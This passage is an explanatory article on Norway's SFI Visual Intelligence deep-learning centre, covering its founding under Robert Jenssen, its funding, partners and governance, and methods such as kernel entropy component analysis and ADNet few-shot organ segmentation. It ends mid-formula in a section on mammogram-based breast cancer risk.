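# Robert Jenssen and the SFI Visual Intelligence centre: how it was founded and how it is directed

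## How Robert Jenssen's research group won a national centre

Visual Intelligence is a Norwegian research centre for deep learning on complex images, such as heart ultrasounds, marine echosounder data and satellite radar images. UiT The Arctic University of Norway hosts the centre in Tromsø. The Research Council of Norway, the state's main research funding agency, funds it from 2020 to 2028 together with a group of companies and public bodies. The director is Robert Jenssen, a professor in UiT's machine learning group. His UiT staff profile, *Robert Jenssen*, also lists part-time posts at the Pioneer Centre for AI in Copenhagen and the Norwegian Computing Center (NR), a private non-profit research foundation in Oslo.

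Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. An image goes in as pixel values and a prediction comes out, for example "fish" or "no fish". Usually, each training example has a label, the correct answer assigned by a person, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the predictions match the labels more closely. Before making its prediction, the network turns the image into a new list of numbers called a representation. In a good representation, two images of the same kind of thing lie close together even if their pixels are very different.

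Deep learning took over image analysis after 2012. That year, a deep network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a clear margin, according to Norwegian Computing Center's *Deep Learning for Applications*. There are millions of labelled photographs of everyday objects, but far fewer labelled liver tumours, because a specialist has to outline each one by hand. Visual Intelligence's *Annual Report 2021* explains that networks trained on photographs are also a poor starting point for scans and sonar, because the statistics of these images are very different.

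### What an SFI is for

Visual Intelligence is an SFI, the Norwegian abbreviation for a Centre for Research-based Innovation. The scheme, which the Research Council started in 2005, funds a host institution and its partners for up to eight years of joint research, a long period for project funding. *Norwegian Centre for Research-based Innovation SFI*, from NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, describes the purpose as collaboration between research groups and companies that do their own research, in fields that matter for innovation and value creation. The scheme is also meant to support technology transfer, international work and the training of researchers.

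Applicants compete in rounds held several years apart. In the 2014 round, an international panel helped pick 17 centres from 57 applications, according to Research Professional News' *Council picks industrial research centres* (2014). Given the scheme's aims, a bid has to convince reviewers that the research is good and that companies will use it.

Few SFI centres have succeeded at both research and innovation. The Danish consultancy DAMVAD Analytics, working with researchers from Cambridge University and RAND Europe, examined 38 centres with more than 500 partners in its *Evaluation of the Scheme for Research-based Innovation (SFI)* (2018). The centres' publications had more scientific impact than the Nordic and EU averages, but the evidence on innovation was weaker. Centres had reported almost 300 innovations, but only 14 percent of the companies surveyed had, because of the scheme, introduced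 something new to their industry or market in the previous three years. When the evaluators grouped the centres by their results, no group excelled at both publishing and commercial innovation. Companies took less part in the research than the evaluators had expected, and the scheme worked poorly for innovation in the public sector. Jenssen's group and its partners applied soon after these findings were published.

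### Jenssen's work before the centre

Jenssen's early research was in information theoretic learning, which uses quantities such as entropy, a measure of how spread out data is, to train and analyse models, rather than simple measures of error. José Príncipe's laboratory at the University of Florida was one of the main ones in the field. Jenssen was a guest researcher there in 2002–2003 and again in spring 2004, according to Norwegian Computing Center's *New research scientist has joined NR*. He later visited Klaus-Robert Müller in Berlin (2008–2009) and Lars Kai Hansen at the Technical University of Denmark (2012–2013).

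The best-known result of this period is a method that Jenssen named kernel entropy component analysis. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two data points are, with values close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. For N points, one estimate of the entropy is

H = −log V, where V = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

V is the average similarity over all pairs. Tightly bunched points give a high V and so a low entropy. The similarities form an N-by-N table, and linear algebra splits such a table into eigenvectors eᵢ, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that gives its weight. V then becomes a sum with one term for each eigenvector:

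V = (1/N²) Σᵢ λᵢ (sum of the entries of eᵢ)².

The older method, kernel principal component analysis, simplifies the data by keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while Jenssen's method keeps those with the largest terms in V. The choices can differ because an eigenvector whose positive and negative entries cancel adds nothing to V, even if its eigenvalue is large. Jenssen's method therefore keeps the part of the data that carries the entropy, which often reveals groups in the data without using any labels.

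The journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* made the paper its featured article in May 2010. Less than two years later, Jenssen, Luis Gómez-Chova and Gustau Camps-Valls had adapted the method to group the contents of satellite images, and their paper on it won a best paper award in remote sensing in 2013. Jenssen had therefore applied a general method in one field, on a small scale, well before the centre set out to do the same with partners in four fields.

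The group in Tromsø grew around this work and moved towards medicine. Jenssen held a second research post at the University Hospital of North Norway, in its centre for integrated care and telemedicine. UiT Machine Learning Group's *Publicity*, the group's own news page, lists a series of joint projects with the hospital. Karl Øyvind Mikalsen won an international prize for a paper on using the free text of health records to find patients with delirium after surgery. The method relies on "anchors", expressions that almost certainly indicate the condition, so clinicians don't have to label the records themselves. Two further grants funded work on decision support that medical staff can understand, and the group joined a national collaboration on machine learning in cancer research. The group also worked outside medicine, with a doctoral project on credit scoring for Santander Consumer Bank and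 Facebook-funded research on detecting fake news.

The link to Oslo came through NR, which appointed Jenssen as an adjunct professor in its department for statistics and image analysis. NR's notice of the appointment is undated, but it mentions a prize from 2013, so it was written that year or later. In the notice, NR describes the post as part of a wider partnership in which the Tromsø group and the department were building up expertise in deep learning. By the time of the SFI bid, the Tromsø group and NR already shared staff and projects, and NR had decades of experience in contract research on images, which Tromsø lacked.

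Visual Intelligence's *News archive* lists a March 2025 item about the Tromsø group from the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*, titled "Norges eldste KI-miljø" (Norway's oldest AI environment). The piece seems to have run in a supplement to the newspaper. NR's publication register lists it as an interview with Jenssen, under the slightly different title *Norges eldste fagmiljø innen KI* (2025). The claim therefore comes from the group's side, whether the wording is Jenssen's or an editor's. It may hold under some definition of AI, but it remains a self-description because neither listing gives a founding year or compares the group with those in Oslo or Trondheim.

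### The 2020 competition

The Research Council opened the next SFI round, the first since the evaluation, in December 2018. Research Professional News' *Proposals for research-based innovation centres sought* (2019) reported that the council wanted at least ten centres to work with companies and public institutions. The council announced NOK 960 million for the round, and applicants asked for about NOK 6.65 billion.

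At that level, the council could fund about one krone in every seven that applicants requested. On 11 June 2020, however, its board chose 22 centres and gave them a total of about NOK 2.1 billion, more than twice the sum in the call. *These are fields in which Norway can lead the way*, from SINTEF, one of the country's largest research institutes, called the round unprecedented. The pandemic, which had reached Norway a few months earlier, may have been one reason for the increase. In a statement that IFE, the Institute for Energy Technology, reproduced, the research minister Henrik Asheim presented the centres as a way to regain lost jobs and create new ones.

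*Arrowhead partner venturing into new horizons*, a news item from the European industrial research project Arrowhead Tools, reported more than 70 applicants. Just under a third won, about the same share as in 2014, when 17 of 57 did. If the council had kept to ten centres, about one in seven would have won. The competition was hard, but the council was unusually generous that year, and nothing public shows whether Visual Intelligence would have been among the first ten.

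The council's award list gives NOK 96 million for Visual Intelligence, or 12 million a year over eight years. The 22 centres shared 2.1 billion, an average of about 95 million each. The council grants the money on a "5+3" basis, so at an even rate about 60 million would cover the first five years and 36 million the last three. At about the same time, Michael Kampffmeyer, an associate professor in Jenssen's group, won a grant for a single image analysis project. The university's news item put it at NOK 12 million in total, the same as one year of council funding for the whole centre. Partners also contribute to the centre, and the local newspaper *iTromsø* put its value at NOK 300 million.

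The published record does not show who initiated the application. On its news page, the Tromsø group states only that it would head the new centre. Guðmundur Jökulsson of Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), a satellite company headquartered in Tromsø, wrote in the first annual report that the company "were invited to join", so the idea did not start with KSAT.

### One kind of data instead of one industry

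Many SFIs serve a single industry. NTNU lists centres for autonomous ships, plugging oil wells and metal production. In the same round as Visual Intelligence, Media City Bergen (2020) announced a centre for media technology, with the broadcasters TV 2 and NRK among its partners. Such a centre has an advantage because its companies know the same market and often want the same thing.

Jenssen and the research partners built their bid around images that standard deep learning handled badly. The users came from medicine and health, marine science, energy and Earth observation, and they all had such images. The bid named four methodological problems shared by these fields: too few labels, too little use of context, no sound measure of uncertainty, and predictions that nobody could explain.

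KSAT's experience shows why this could appeal to a company. In 2018 it started a team to automate its detection of ships and oil spills, and tried machine learning on radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. The results were encouraging but left open which model to use, whether training data from several radar instruments could be combined well, and how to quantify the reliability of a detection. Jökulsson wrote that KSAT knew its sensors in detail but had no real capacity for research on such general questions. A hospital that wants to find tumours in scans has to answer nearly the same questions. Anita Schumacher, the head of the University Hospital of North Norway and chair of the centre's board, remarked on how similar the problems of companies such as Equinor and KSAT were to those of the public bodies.

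These statements come from partners in the centre's own annual report, so they are better evidence of why organisations joined than of whether methods carry over from one field to another. Other points in favour of the bid are easier to check. UiT was already hosting an SFI on remote sensing in the Arctic (CIRFA) and NR one on statistics and large data sets (BigInsight), so both knew how the scheme worked. BigInsight was also a precedent for a centre that starts from methods. Recruitment also gave companies a reason to join that did not depend on any one method working. DAMVAD Analytics found that more than a third of the doctoral graduates from the first generation of SFIs went on to the private sector, and KSAT said it hoped to hire from the centre.

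The risks were considerable, and the evaluation had described several of them in advance. Half of the user partners were public bodies, and the scheme had worked badly for public-sector innovation. The budget was small for such a wide programme, at 12 million a year across four fields, or an average of 3 million each. Researchers at a centre of this kind can also drift towards general problems, which make good papers, and leave each partner with a method that doesn't quite fit its data. Partners can counter this by assigning their own people to the work, but they cannot always do so. Erik Steen of GE Vingmed Ultrasound, which makes heart scanners, wrote that the company's participation would be "a bit limited" at first for lack of resources, and that for two years it would mainly work on automated distance measurements.

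Another AI centre, NorwAI at NTNU, also won. Its partners included banks, media companies and energy firms, and, like Visual Intelligence, it had both the University of Oslo and NR as research partners. The two bids had much in common, including an interest in explainable models and the hope that partners from different sectors would gain from working together, but they differed in their data. NorwAI expected its industrial partners to gain most from personalised services and from "digital twins", computer models that follow a physical system as it runs. Visual Intelligence kept to images and was in that sense narrower, though its users ranged from a cancer registry to an oil company.

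UiT's rector, Anne Husebekk, officially opened the centre on 14 January 2021. The fourth Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference, which the Tromsø group helps to organise, began the same day. It took place online because of the pandemic, with 200 registered participants from 20 countries. The centre's first doctoral students started work that month.

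## How the centre is organised, financed and directed

Jenssen runs the centre with two co-directors, one from each of the other research partners. Anne Solberg is a professor at the University of Oslo, and Line Eikvil works at NR. Inger Solheim, the administrative coordinator, is the fourth member of the management team. All four co-wrote the annual report for 2025, which came out on 1 April 2026 according to UiT's profile of Jenssen. The management team from the first year therefore seems to have stayed together.

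The centre has a board above its management. In 2021 each of the eight user partners and three research partners had one seat on it, and Anita Schumacher of the University Hospital of North Norway, a user partner, was the chair. If each seat carries one vote, the users can outvote the researchers. However, a board seat requires little from a company, so it is weaker evidence of involvement than staff time or money.

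The centre also has an international advisory committee for science and innovation. In 2021 its three members came from universities in Finland, Denmark and Germany, and none came from a company.

### The partners in 2021 and 2026

The user partners are spread unevenly over the four innovation areas. The table compares the partners listed in the 2021 annual report with those listed in mid-2026 on *Visual Intelligence*, NR's web page about the centre.

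| Innovation area | User partners in 2021 | User partners in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | University Hospital of North Norway, Cancer Registry of Norway, Helse Nord IKT, GE Vingmed Ultrasound | University Hospital of North Norway, Cancer Registry of Norway, Northern Norway Regional Health Authority, GE Healthcare |
| Marine science | Institute of Marine Research | Institute of Marine Research |
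| Energy | Equinor | Equinor, Aker BP |
| Earth observation | KSAT, Terratec | KSAT |

The differences in medicine are probably only in naming. Helse Nord IKT is the regional health authority's IT provider, and GE Vingmed is part of GE Healthcare. Outside medicine, the Oslo-based aerial survey company Terratec left the consortium and the oil company Aker BP joined. Both changes came after 2021 and probably before 27 August 2025, when NR created its page.

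Terratec had wanted to detect new buildings and roads in aerial photographs automatically, to update its maps with less manual work. The centre had a first method for buildings by the end of 2021, but no remaining partner has an obvious need for it. Aker BP works with Equinor and NR on a foundation model for seismic data, a large model that learns general patterns from mostly unlabelled data and that users then adapt to specific tasks. The consortium still has four companies and four public bodies, but two of the companies now produce oil and gas.

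### Four areas by four challenges

The research programme is organised as a grid of innovation areas and research challenges. A project on uncertainty in heart measurements, for example, belongs to the medicine area and to the challenge of confidence and uncertainty. In 2021 each innovation area had a principal investigator from one research partner and co-investigators from the other two. UiT led medicine and Earth observation, with Jenssen in charge of medicine, and NR led marine science and energy.

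The grid is meant to help researchers reuse a method when the same problem turns up in another partner's data. The 2021 report includes an example involving landmarks, specific points that a network has to find in an image. GE Vingmed needs them to measure the heart in ultrasound images, and the Cancer Registry needs them to check whether a breast is correctly positioned in a mammogram. The researchers expected the ultrasound work to help with the mammograms. Both partners work in medicine, though, so this transfer is easier than one from medical images to satellite images.

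Visual Intelligence also listed 27 key researchers in 2021, with the innovation areas and research challenges each worked on. All nine from UiT had at least one research challenge. Of the 14 from NR, only Eikvil did, and the other 13 had only innovation areas. This suggests a division of labour in which Tromsø develops general methods and NR adapts them to particular data. It also means that much of the transfer between fields depends on individuals such as Arnt-Børre Salberg of NR, who worked on both marine science and Earth observation. Eight of the NR researchers covered more than one area.

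KSAT has a problem in every column of the grid. It owns a huge archive of past satellite analyses, but its staff made them under time pressure and to different customers' specifications, so they are unreliable as labels. KSAT also wants to use context by combining radar with optical images, and its later work with NR on oil spills adds wind speed and direction. Its customers have to act on a detection almost immediately, so they need to know how confident the system is. KSAT also wants to trace how the system reached a result.

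KSAT joined partly for commercial reasons. Satellites were becoming cheaper and more numerous, and Jökulsson, the company's chief architect for processing and analysis, wrote that manual quality control could not keep up with the data. KSAT wanted a fully automated service of the same quality. It hoped the centre would provide research capacity that the company lacked, along with advice, methods it could put into operation, and a place to test ideas.

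The centre collected this testimony for its own report. It asked three partners for their thoughts on the centre and the gains they envisioned, but did not ask about costs or doubts. KSAT's actions are better evidence. In 2021 it put considerable effort into storage and computing facilities where outside researchers and students could work with its data. According to Visual Intelligence, KSAT won an Industrial PhD grant from the Research Council in June 2025 for a project closely tied to the centre's work on Earth observation.

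Hospital data are harder to make available, and medical projects at the centre depend on offices that Jenssen does not direct. Researchers needed approval from a regional ethics committee before they could prepare the hospital's CT scans for work on liver tumours. In 2021 the centre began quarterly planning meetings with the hospital and Helse Nord IKT, which extracts the data. The hospital then set up a task force to write guidelines for data requests. The task force also responded to government consultations on new rules for health data. The same year, the hospital and UiT founded a separate unit, SPKI, to bring AI into clinical use, with Jenssen as its technical adviser.

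### Money and output in the first year

The centre's budget in 2021 was NOK 22.8 million. The local newspaper's figure of 300 million for the whole period would mean an average of 37.5 million a year, so the centre started well below that level, as one would expect while it was still recruiting. The accounts list both what each group contributed and what it spent, in millions of kroner:

| | Contributed | Spent |
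|---|---|---|
| Research Council | 8.2 | – |
| UiT, including equipment | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| University of Oslo and NR | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Companies | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Public user partners | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Total | 22.8 | 22.8 |

User partners contributed 9.4 million, or 41 percent of the total, but spent 7.7 million. Most of their contribution was probably work by their own staff. If each partner's money went first to its own costs, about 1.7 million was left for the research partners, which covered roughly 11 percent of the 15.1 million they spent. The Research Council and the research partners paid for the rest.

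This arrangement may be reasonable. When a hospital's radiologists outline tumours for a training set, they provide something the researchers could not easily buy. The evaluators of the SFI scheme had also wanted users to take a larger part in the research. But the four companies spent an average of only about 0.6 million each, probably less than the cost of one full-time engineer.

The public bodies contributed more than twice as much as the companies. All four public partners work in medicine or marine science, and these fields also received more than the other research areas. Medicine received 8.4 million and marine science 6.0 million, compared with 2.7 million for Earth observation and 2.4 million for energy. The rest went to coordination and equipment. In its first year, the centre therefore spent most in the part of the economy where DAMVAD Analytics had found the SFI scheme least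 effective at producing innovation.

For 2021 the centre reported 18 scientific publications, 38 reports and presentations for users, and ten new or improved methods, models or prototypes. Four doctoral students and seven master's students completed theses. These counts somewhat overstate the centre's own output in its first year. All four doctoral students had funding from other sources, and two of the publications are about trying on clothes virtually, which has little to do with any partner's data. The report also describes ten "innovation highlights", presumably the same ten methods, models or prototypes. One of them, for KSAT, consisted of first tests of a ship detection model and the new computing facilities.

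The centre's stated strategy for turning research into innovation is to publish with users and to set up pilot software that they can develop further. Users therefore still have work to do after a pilot is finished, and the number of pilots does not measure how many partners went on to use them.

### Steering through students, meetings and guests

In 2021 the centre paid for only five of the 24 doctoral students it counted. Associated projects with their own grants and aims paid for the other 19. This lets the centre include more students than its small budget could support, but it also means that Jenssen and his co-directors cannot use funding to set most of the students' topics.

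The Visual Intelligence Graduate School, founded in 2021, gives them some influence over the whole group. It brings together early-career researchers from all three research partners and covers transferable skills, ethics and open science. Ingrid Utseth, a researcher at NR, said that the school let her meet others at her stage, which is hard after leaving university. The centre also runs an online seminar every two weeks. James Claxton, who had just studied physics in Oslo, found the seminars in early 2021, liked them and applied for a doctoral post at the centre.

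The consortium meets once a year for the Visual Intelligence Days. About 70 people came to the first meeting, in Oslo in October 2021, and 85 came in 2025. On the second day of the 2021 meeting, participants discussed the four research challenges across all fields. On the third, the user partners presented their data and discussed possible projects within each innovation area, so they could raise problems before researchers had settled on a method.

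The Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference, held in Tromsø each January, is aimed at a wider audience. Keynote speakers in 2021 included Lars Kai Hansen, Jenssen's former host in Denmark, and Roland Vollgraf, head of research at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Its proceedings count as a scientific channel in Norway's national register, so students can publish early work nearby. The conference has since added a winter school and events for companies. UiT's *NLDL 2026* announced the fourth edition of a session on what AI can do for industry. Companies presented themselves to students at another event, which UiT organised with the national AI research consortium NORA and the regional employers' association. The conference helps the centre with recruitment as well as research.

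In 2021 the centre signed a collaboration agreement with the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. The centre says it was the first Norwegian research centre to do so. The agreement covers long-term research collaboration, student exchange, joint supervision and jointly funded projects. It came about largely through Mark Girolami, the institute's chief scientist, who also held a part-time professorship in Jenssen's group. Andrea Marinoni, who led the work on Earth observation, spent the autumn of 2021 with Girolami's group in Cambridge, and researchers from the two sides met in Tromsø in September 2025. These contacts show that the collaboration has lasted, but joint grants or papers would be stronger evidence of its success.

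### The midway assessment

An SFI has to pass an assessment before the Research Council of Norway funds its last three years. The council described the procedure in its 2019 evaluation of the previous 17 centres. Evaluators visited each centre for a day, about three and a half years after it started, to help the council decide on further funding and to advise the centre. SFI Smart Maritime, one of the 17, received recommendations for improvement and a "green light", meaning that it did not have to change its plans.

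The 2020 centres were assessed in 2024 and 2025. According to *Underway Assessment*, from the cybersecurity centre SFI NORCICS, the council approved that centre for continuation and the panel's full report is public. No such report on Visual Intelligence could be found, and the centre's news archive for March to October 2025 does not mention an assessment. The council has very probably approved Visual Intelligence's last three years, since the centre was still active in 2026 and NR gives 2028 as its final year. But approval alone would not show what the panel thought of the research or whether it asked for changes.

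### [AI]² and the debate on Norwegian AI

UiT is now building a second organisation from the same research environment, the Arctic Institute for AI in Science and Innovation, or [AI]². *Up to 5 PhD Fellows in Machine Learning at the Arctic Institute*, a UiT job advertisement with a June 2026 deadline, describes the institute as a strategic flagship that grows partly out of Visual Intelligence. Jenssen gave a talk on both the centre and the institute in 2026, but his university profile lists him as director only of the centre.

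The advertisement says that researchers should first identify an important problem, together with the people who face it, and then develop a suitable method, rather than develop a favourite "AI hammer" and look for problems it might solve. Visual Intelligence works somewhat differently, because its bid specified four methodological problems in advance and every project has to fit both a user and at least one of these problems.

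The rule leaves less freedom than it seems to, because the university had already chosen the themes for the five posts. Two or three posts concern local weather and forecasting, such as wind fields for drones on search and rescue missions, or the extent of sea ice. One or two concern surveillance of land and sea, including detecting ships and oil spills, and one concerns monitoring infrastructure. The university had also decided that the work would build on neural networks, so a problem best solved with a simpler statistical method would be an awkward fit.

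With these themes, Jenssen's group moves beyond images and closer to security policy. The advertisement mentions geopolitical competition in the Arctic as well as environmental change. Jenssen also works with colleagues from Tromsø and the Danish Meteorological Institute in *arctic ai*, a Danish programme on climate forecasting. The new doctoral students will belong to the centre's graduate school and help organise its conference, so [AI]² could keep both going after the SFI funding ends.

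Jenssen has also taken part in the debate on how much of its own AI expertise Norway needs. In 2025 he gave a keynote at NORA's annual conference in Halden and joined a panel on AI as critical national infrastructure. That August, the centre and its former competitor NorwAI were among the hosts of a session on research-driven innovation at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival.

Jenssen returned to Arendal in August 2026 for two events. The first, on 11 August, was about how AI could make Arctic societies more resilient and secure. The second, two days later, was about the value of Norwegian AI expertise, "own models" and national capacity for innovation. Eikvil took part, as did Karianne Tung, who had visited UiT as digitalisation minister a year earlier. The published listings give the topics and participants but not his arguments.

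The centre's seismic model is a good example of a Norwegian model. NR and the two oil companies trained it on data from Diskos, Norway's national repository for petroleum data, using the Norwegian supercomputer Olivia. The case for building such a model in Norway is fairly strong, because the data, users and expertise are all there. The case for building general-purpose models is much weaker, because Norway has no comparable advantage in data and the leading developers have far more computing power.

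On 28 September 2026 Jenssen and three co-authors, including UiT's rector Dag Rune Olsen, published "En anbefaling til statsminister Støre" (A recommendation to Prime Minister Støre). The timing suggests that the piece is connected to AI, though its title does not mention it. A week earlier, Støre and Finland's president had launched an appeal for better control of AI, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported for the broadcaster NRK in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. The commentator Arild Haraldsen had also called for a new national AI strategy that month in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (Haraldsen, 2026), writing that the new digitalisation minister had to balance dependence on foreign technology companies against the wish for more national freedom of action.

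Jenssen has a stake in this debate, since a policy of building national expertise would probably mean more money for centres like his. Anne Kjersti Fahlvik of the Research Council, which funds the centre, was on the programme with him on 13 August. She also joined another panel in Arendal that year, on why Norwegian research leads to so little business. As background to that discussion, Stokke (2026) wrote in *A lot of research* that Norway spends more public money on research per person than almost any other country, yet ranks only 20th on the Global Innovation Index. Anyone arguing for more national AI research therefore also has to explain how companies and public bodies will use the results.

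## Learning from few labels and using context

Visual Intelligence defines its first research challenge, learning from limited data, as a shortage of labels rather than images. A partner may own a vast archive with few labelled images, and the existing labels may be incomplete, inconsistent or made for another purpose. The second challenge, context and dependencies, concerns what information a network can use besides the pixels. A standard image network processes each pixel together with its neighbours, but cannot easily use an expert's knowledge of anatomy or physics, or data from another instrument.

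Most user partners told the centre that they needed immediate help with limited data, so the researchers put much of their early effort into that problem. Labels are scarce for a similar reason in every field. Experts have to provide them, as they do the outlines of liver tumours, and their time is expensive. Equinor's geologists interpreted seismic data to find oil, not to train networks, and generally left the interpretations incomplete. For some fish species, the Institute of Marine Research records only the percentage of each species within a large region of an echogram, not the outline of each school.

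One way round the shortage is to train on unlabelled images as well. Changkyu Choi, a doctoral student in Tromsø, and colleagues used echosounder data from the institute to train a network to classify the labelled examples while also sorting all examples, labelled or not, into clusters. With a tenth of the labels, it performed about as well as a network trained on all of them.

Partners also share the problem that their models lack context an expert would have, but the missing information differs. A marine scientist reading an echogram knows what a trawl caught nearby at about the same time. A cardiologist knows roughly how the measuring points on a heart lie relative to one another. In 2021 the centre built this knowledge of the heart into a network for GE Vingmed's ultrasound images, using a graph that links each point to the others. The points then fitted together more plausibly than with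 the company's existing method, but the measurements were no more accurate.

### Segmenting an organ from one labelled slice

Segmenting an image means deciding, for every pixel, whether it belongs to a given structure such as the liver. An ordinary network needs many outlined scans to learn this and must be retrained for each new organ. In *Anomaly Detection-Inspired Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation Through Self-Supervision With Supervoxels* (2022), Hansen, Gautam and colleagues presented ADNet, a method that trains without human labels and then segments a new organ from a single outlined slice. All four authors, including Jenssen, belonged to the Tromsø group.

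The training tasks come from the scans themselves. An algorithm first divides each three-dimensional scan into supervoxels, which are clumps of neighbouring points with similar brightness. It then picks one clump at random and treats it as if it were an organ. The network receives two slices that cut through the clump, one with the clump outlined, and has to find the clump in the other. A random distortion of one slice keeps the network from relying on exact shape or brightness. After 50,000 rounds, the network can match regions between slices without having been trained on labelled organs.

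To segment a real organ, the network turns each slice into a grid of feature vectors F(x, y), which are lists of 256 numbers describing small patches of the image. The average of the vectors inside the expert's outline is the prototype p. Every position in a new slice then gets an anomaly score:

S(x, y) = −20 × F(x, y)·p / (|F(x, y)| |p|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so S is −20 when they point the same way and +20 when they point in opposite directions. A threshold T, which the network learns during training, turns the score into a probability that the position belongs to the organ:

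P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 (S − T))).

P is above one half when S is below T. Training also includes a small penalty that pushes T down, so that only positions close to the prototype are classified as organ.

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Suppose the outlined organ covers three positions, with vectors (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 4). Their average, the prototype, is (4, 3). With T = −17, three positions in a new slice get these results:

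| Vector | Cosine | Score S | Probability of organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | −19.2 | 0.75 |
| (5, 0) | 0.80 | −16.0 | 0.38 |
| (4, −3) | 0.28 | −5.6 | 0.003 |

Only the first position counts as organ. If T were −15, the second would too, and the outline would spread into the surrounding tissue.

The method differs from earlier ones mainly in having no prototype for the background. The background of an abdominal scan is everything except the organ in question, and one labelled slice shows only part of it. ALPNet, the strongest earlier method, used an average of 246 prototypes to cover the background's variety.

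A single prototype works only if the organ looks much the same throughout. Hansen and colleagues give the heart's left ventricle as a possible exception, since it contains both blood and muscle. In the invented example, suppose half of an organ has the vector (5, 0) and the other half (0, 5). The prototype is then (2.5, 2.5), both halves score −14.1, and with T = −17 the network rejects the entire organ, including the positions that the expert outlined. This failure is easy to detect by running the method on the labelled slice. A possible remedy is to use several prototypes and merge the results.

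### How well it worked

The group tested ADNet on two public collections of MRI scans, 35 of the heart and 20 of the abdomen. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so 100 percent is a perfect match. When the slices containing the organ were identified in advance, as in earlier studies, ADNet scored 75.8 percent on the heart and 78.8 percent on the abdomen, nearly the same as ALPNet's 74.6 and 78.5 percent.

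In practice, an expert would have to scroll through every new scan to supply that information, so the group added a harder test in which the model searched the whole scan. ADNet scored 69.6 and ALPNet 67.7 for the heart, but the gap was wider for the abdomen, where they scored 72.4 and 52.1.

Hansen and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the absence of background prototypes, but their experiments suggest that the training tasks mattered more. ALPNet had learned from flat patches within single slices. When the group trained it on three-dimensional supervoxels instead, its abdominal score rose to 68.1. ADNet trained on flat patches reached only 54.0. Most of the 20-point gain therefore came from the three-dimensional training tasks, and dropping the background prototypes added about four points.

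Supervoxels also cause errors. The border between the left kidney and the spleen is faint in some slices, and one such slice is enough to put both organs in the same supervoxel. The network then learns to treat them as one. It scored 62 on the left kidney and 64 on the spleen, compared with 86 on the right kidney. An average over all organs would hide these low scores, so a user needs the score for each organ.

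These research results come from small collections of scans. Each model was trained and tested on scans from the same collection, so the experiments don't show how well it would work at another hospital. The abdominal organs were also healthy. Tumours vary more than kidneys, so one prototype is likely to fit them less well.

### From few labels to partial labels

The 2022 method is now mainly of historical interest. NR is exploring whether foundation models, like the centre's seismic one, can reduce manual annotation of medical images. These models can learn by reconstructing hidden parts of unlabelled images. Hansen has since moved to SPKI, the clinical AI centre at the University Hospital of North Norway, and has worked with the group on mammograms.

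In 2021, researchers on the centre's liver tumour project trained an ordinary segmentation network on CT scans that the hospital's clinicians had outlined. They also began to extract weak labels from radiology reports, such as the number of tumours or their approximate position. The reports require no extra work from radiologists, who have already written them, but a description such as "two lesions in the right lobe" does not identify which pixels are tumour.

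By 2026 the group was working on segmenting the liver, its blood vessels and tumours from partially labelled CT, where one scan may have only the liver outlined and another only the tumours. If training treats everything without an outline as background, the network learns to treat tumours as background in scans where only the liver is outlined. A common remedy is to count errors only for the structures labelled in each scan. Even then, if all the tumour outlines come from one hospital, the network may learn to associate tumours with that hospital's scanner. Testing on fully labelled scans from a different hospital would reveal both errors.

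### Oil spills and the wind

Oil slicks appear as dark patches in satellite radar images because oil suppresses the small, wind-raised ripples that reflect the signal back to the satellite. Calm water also looks dark, so an analyst who knows there was almost no wind will have more doubt that a dark patch is oil than one who sees only the image.

Neural networks were already good at finding oil slicks before the centre's own work began. In *Large-scale detection and categorization of oil spills from SAR images* (2020), Bianchi, Espeseth and Borch, of UiT and the Norwegian research institute NORCE, reported results comparable to those of human operators. Their system also sorted the slicks by shape and texture. In *Deep learning based automatic detection of offshore oil slicks using SAR data* (2022), the better of two networks found more than 92 percent of the slicks in the test set. That study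 used wind speed when evaluating the detections and left a model that combines wind and radar data to future work. The hope was that such a model would raise fewer false alarms, which the detection rate does not measure.

NR and KSAT are now trying this combination with foundation models for radar images. NR reports that the wind data improve the model's performance but gives no figures. The work is still exploratory and is separate from the oil-spill service that KSAT already sells.

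Adding wind data also introduces a new source of error. Suppose 90% of the labelled spills in an archive come from days with moderate wind, while most of the clean images come from calm days. A network could then score well by using the wind speed and largely ignoring the image. It would miss a spill on a calm day, and a test set from the same archive would not reveal the problem. One check is to keep the radar image fixed and change only the wind. If the network's label for a patch of empty sea changes to "oil" when the wind rises, the network has learned a spurious cue. Separate scores for light, moderate and strong wind would also help.

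Using location carries the same risk, because a detector that learns to associate oil with nearby platforms may miss oil that a ship discharges elsewhere. Comparing locations is still useful for finding the source of a known slick. In 2021 KSAT's summer interns grouped old spills by shared origin and compared their positions with those of offshore installations, to separate natural seeps from man-made spills.

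### Breast cancer risk from successive mammograms

In breast cancer screening, the missing context is often the earlier mammograms, which radiologists compare with the new one because a change in the tissue can be an early sign of cancer. Solveig Thrun, a researcher in the Tromsø group, has worked on networks that make the same comparison and estimate a woman's risk of being diagnosed with cancer within one to five years.

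Comparing two mammograms pixel by pixel does not work because the breast is positioned and compressed differently each time. If a dense spot has moved by a centimetre, subtracting the old image from the new one makes it look as if one spot has appeared and another has vanished, although the tissue is unchanged. Thrun, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, measured how much this misalignment matters.

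Their best method has four steps. A network called MammoRegNet compares the two images and calculates how far each point of the old one must move to match the new one. A second network, taken from the established risk model Mirai, turns both images into grids of features. The method then applies the calculated shifts to the old grid and subtracts the result from the new grid, which leaves a map of change. Finally, the model adds up the risk year by year:

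z(t) = b + h₁ + … + h_t,

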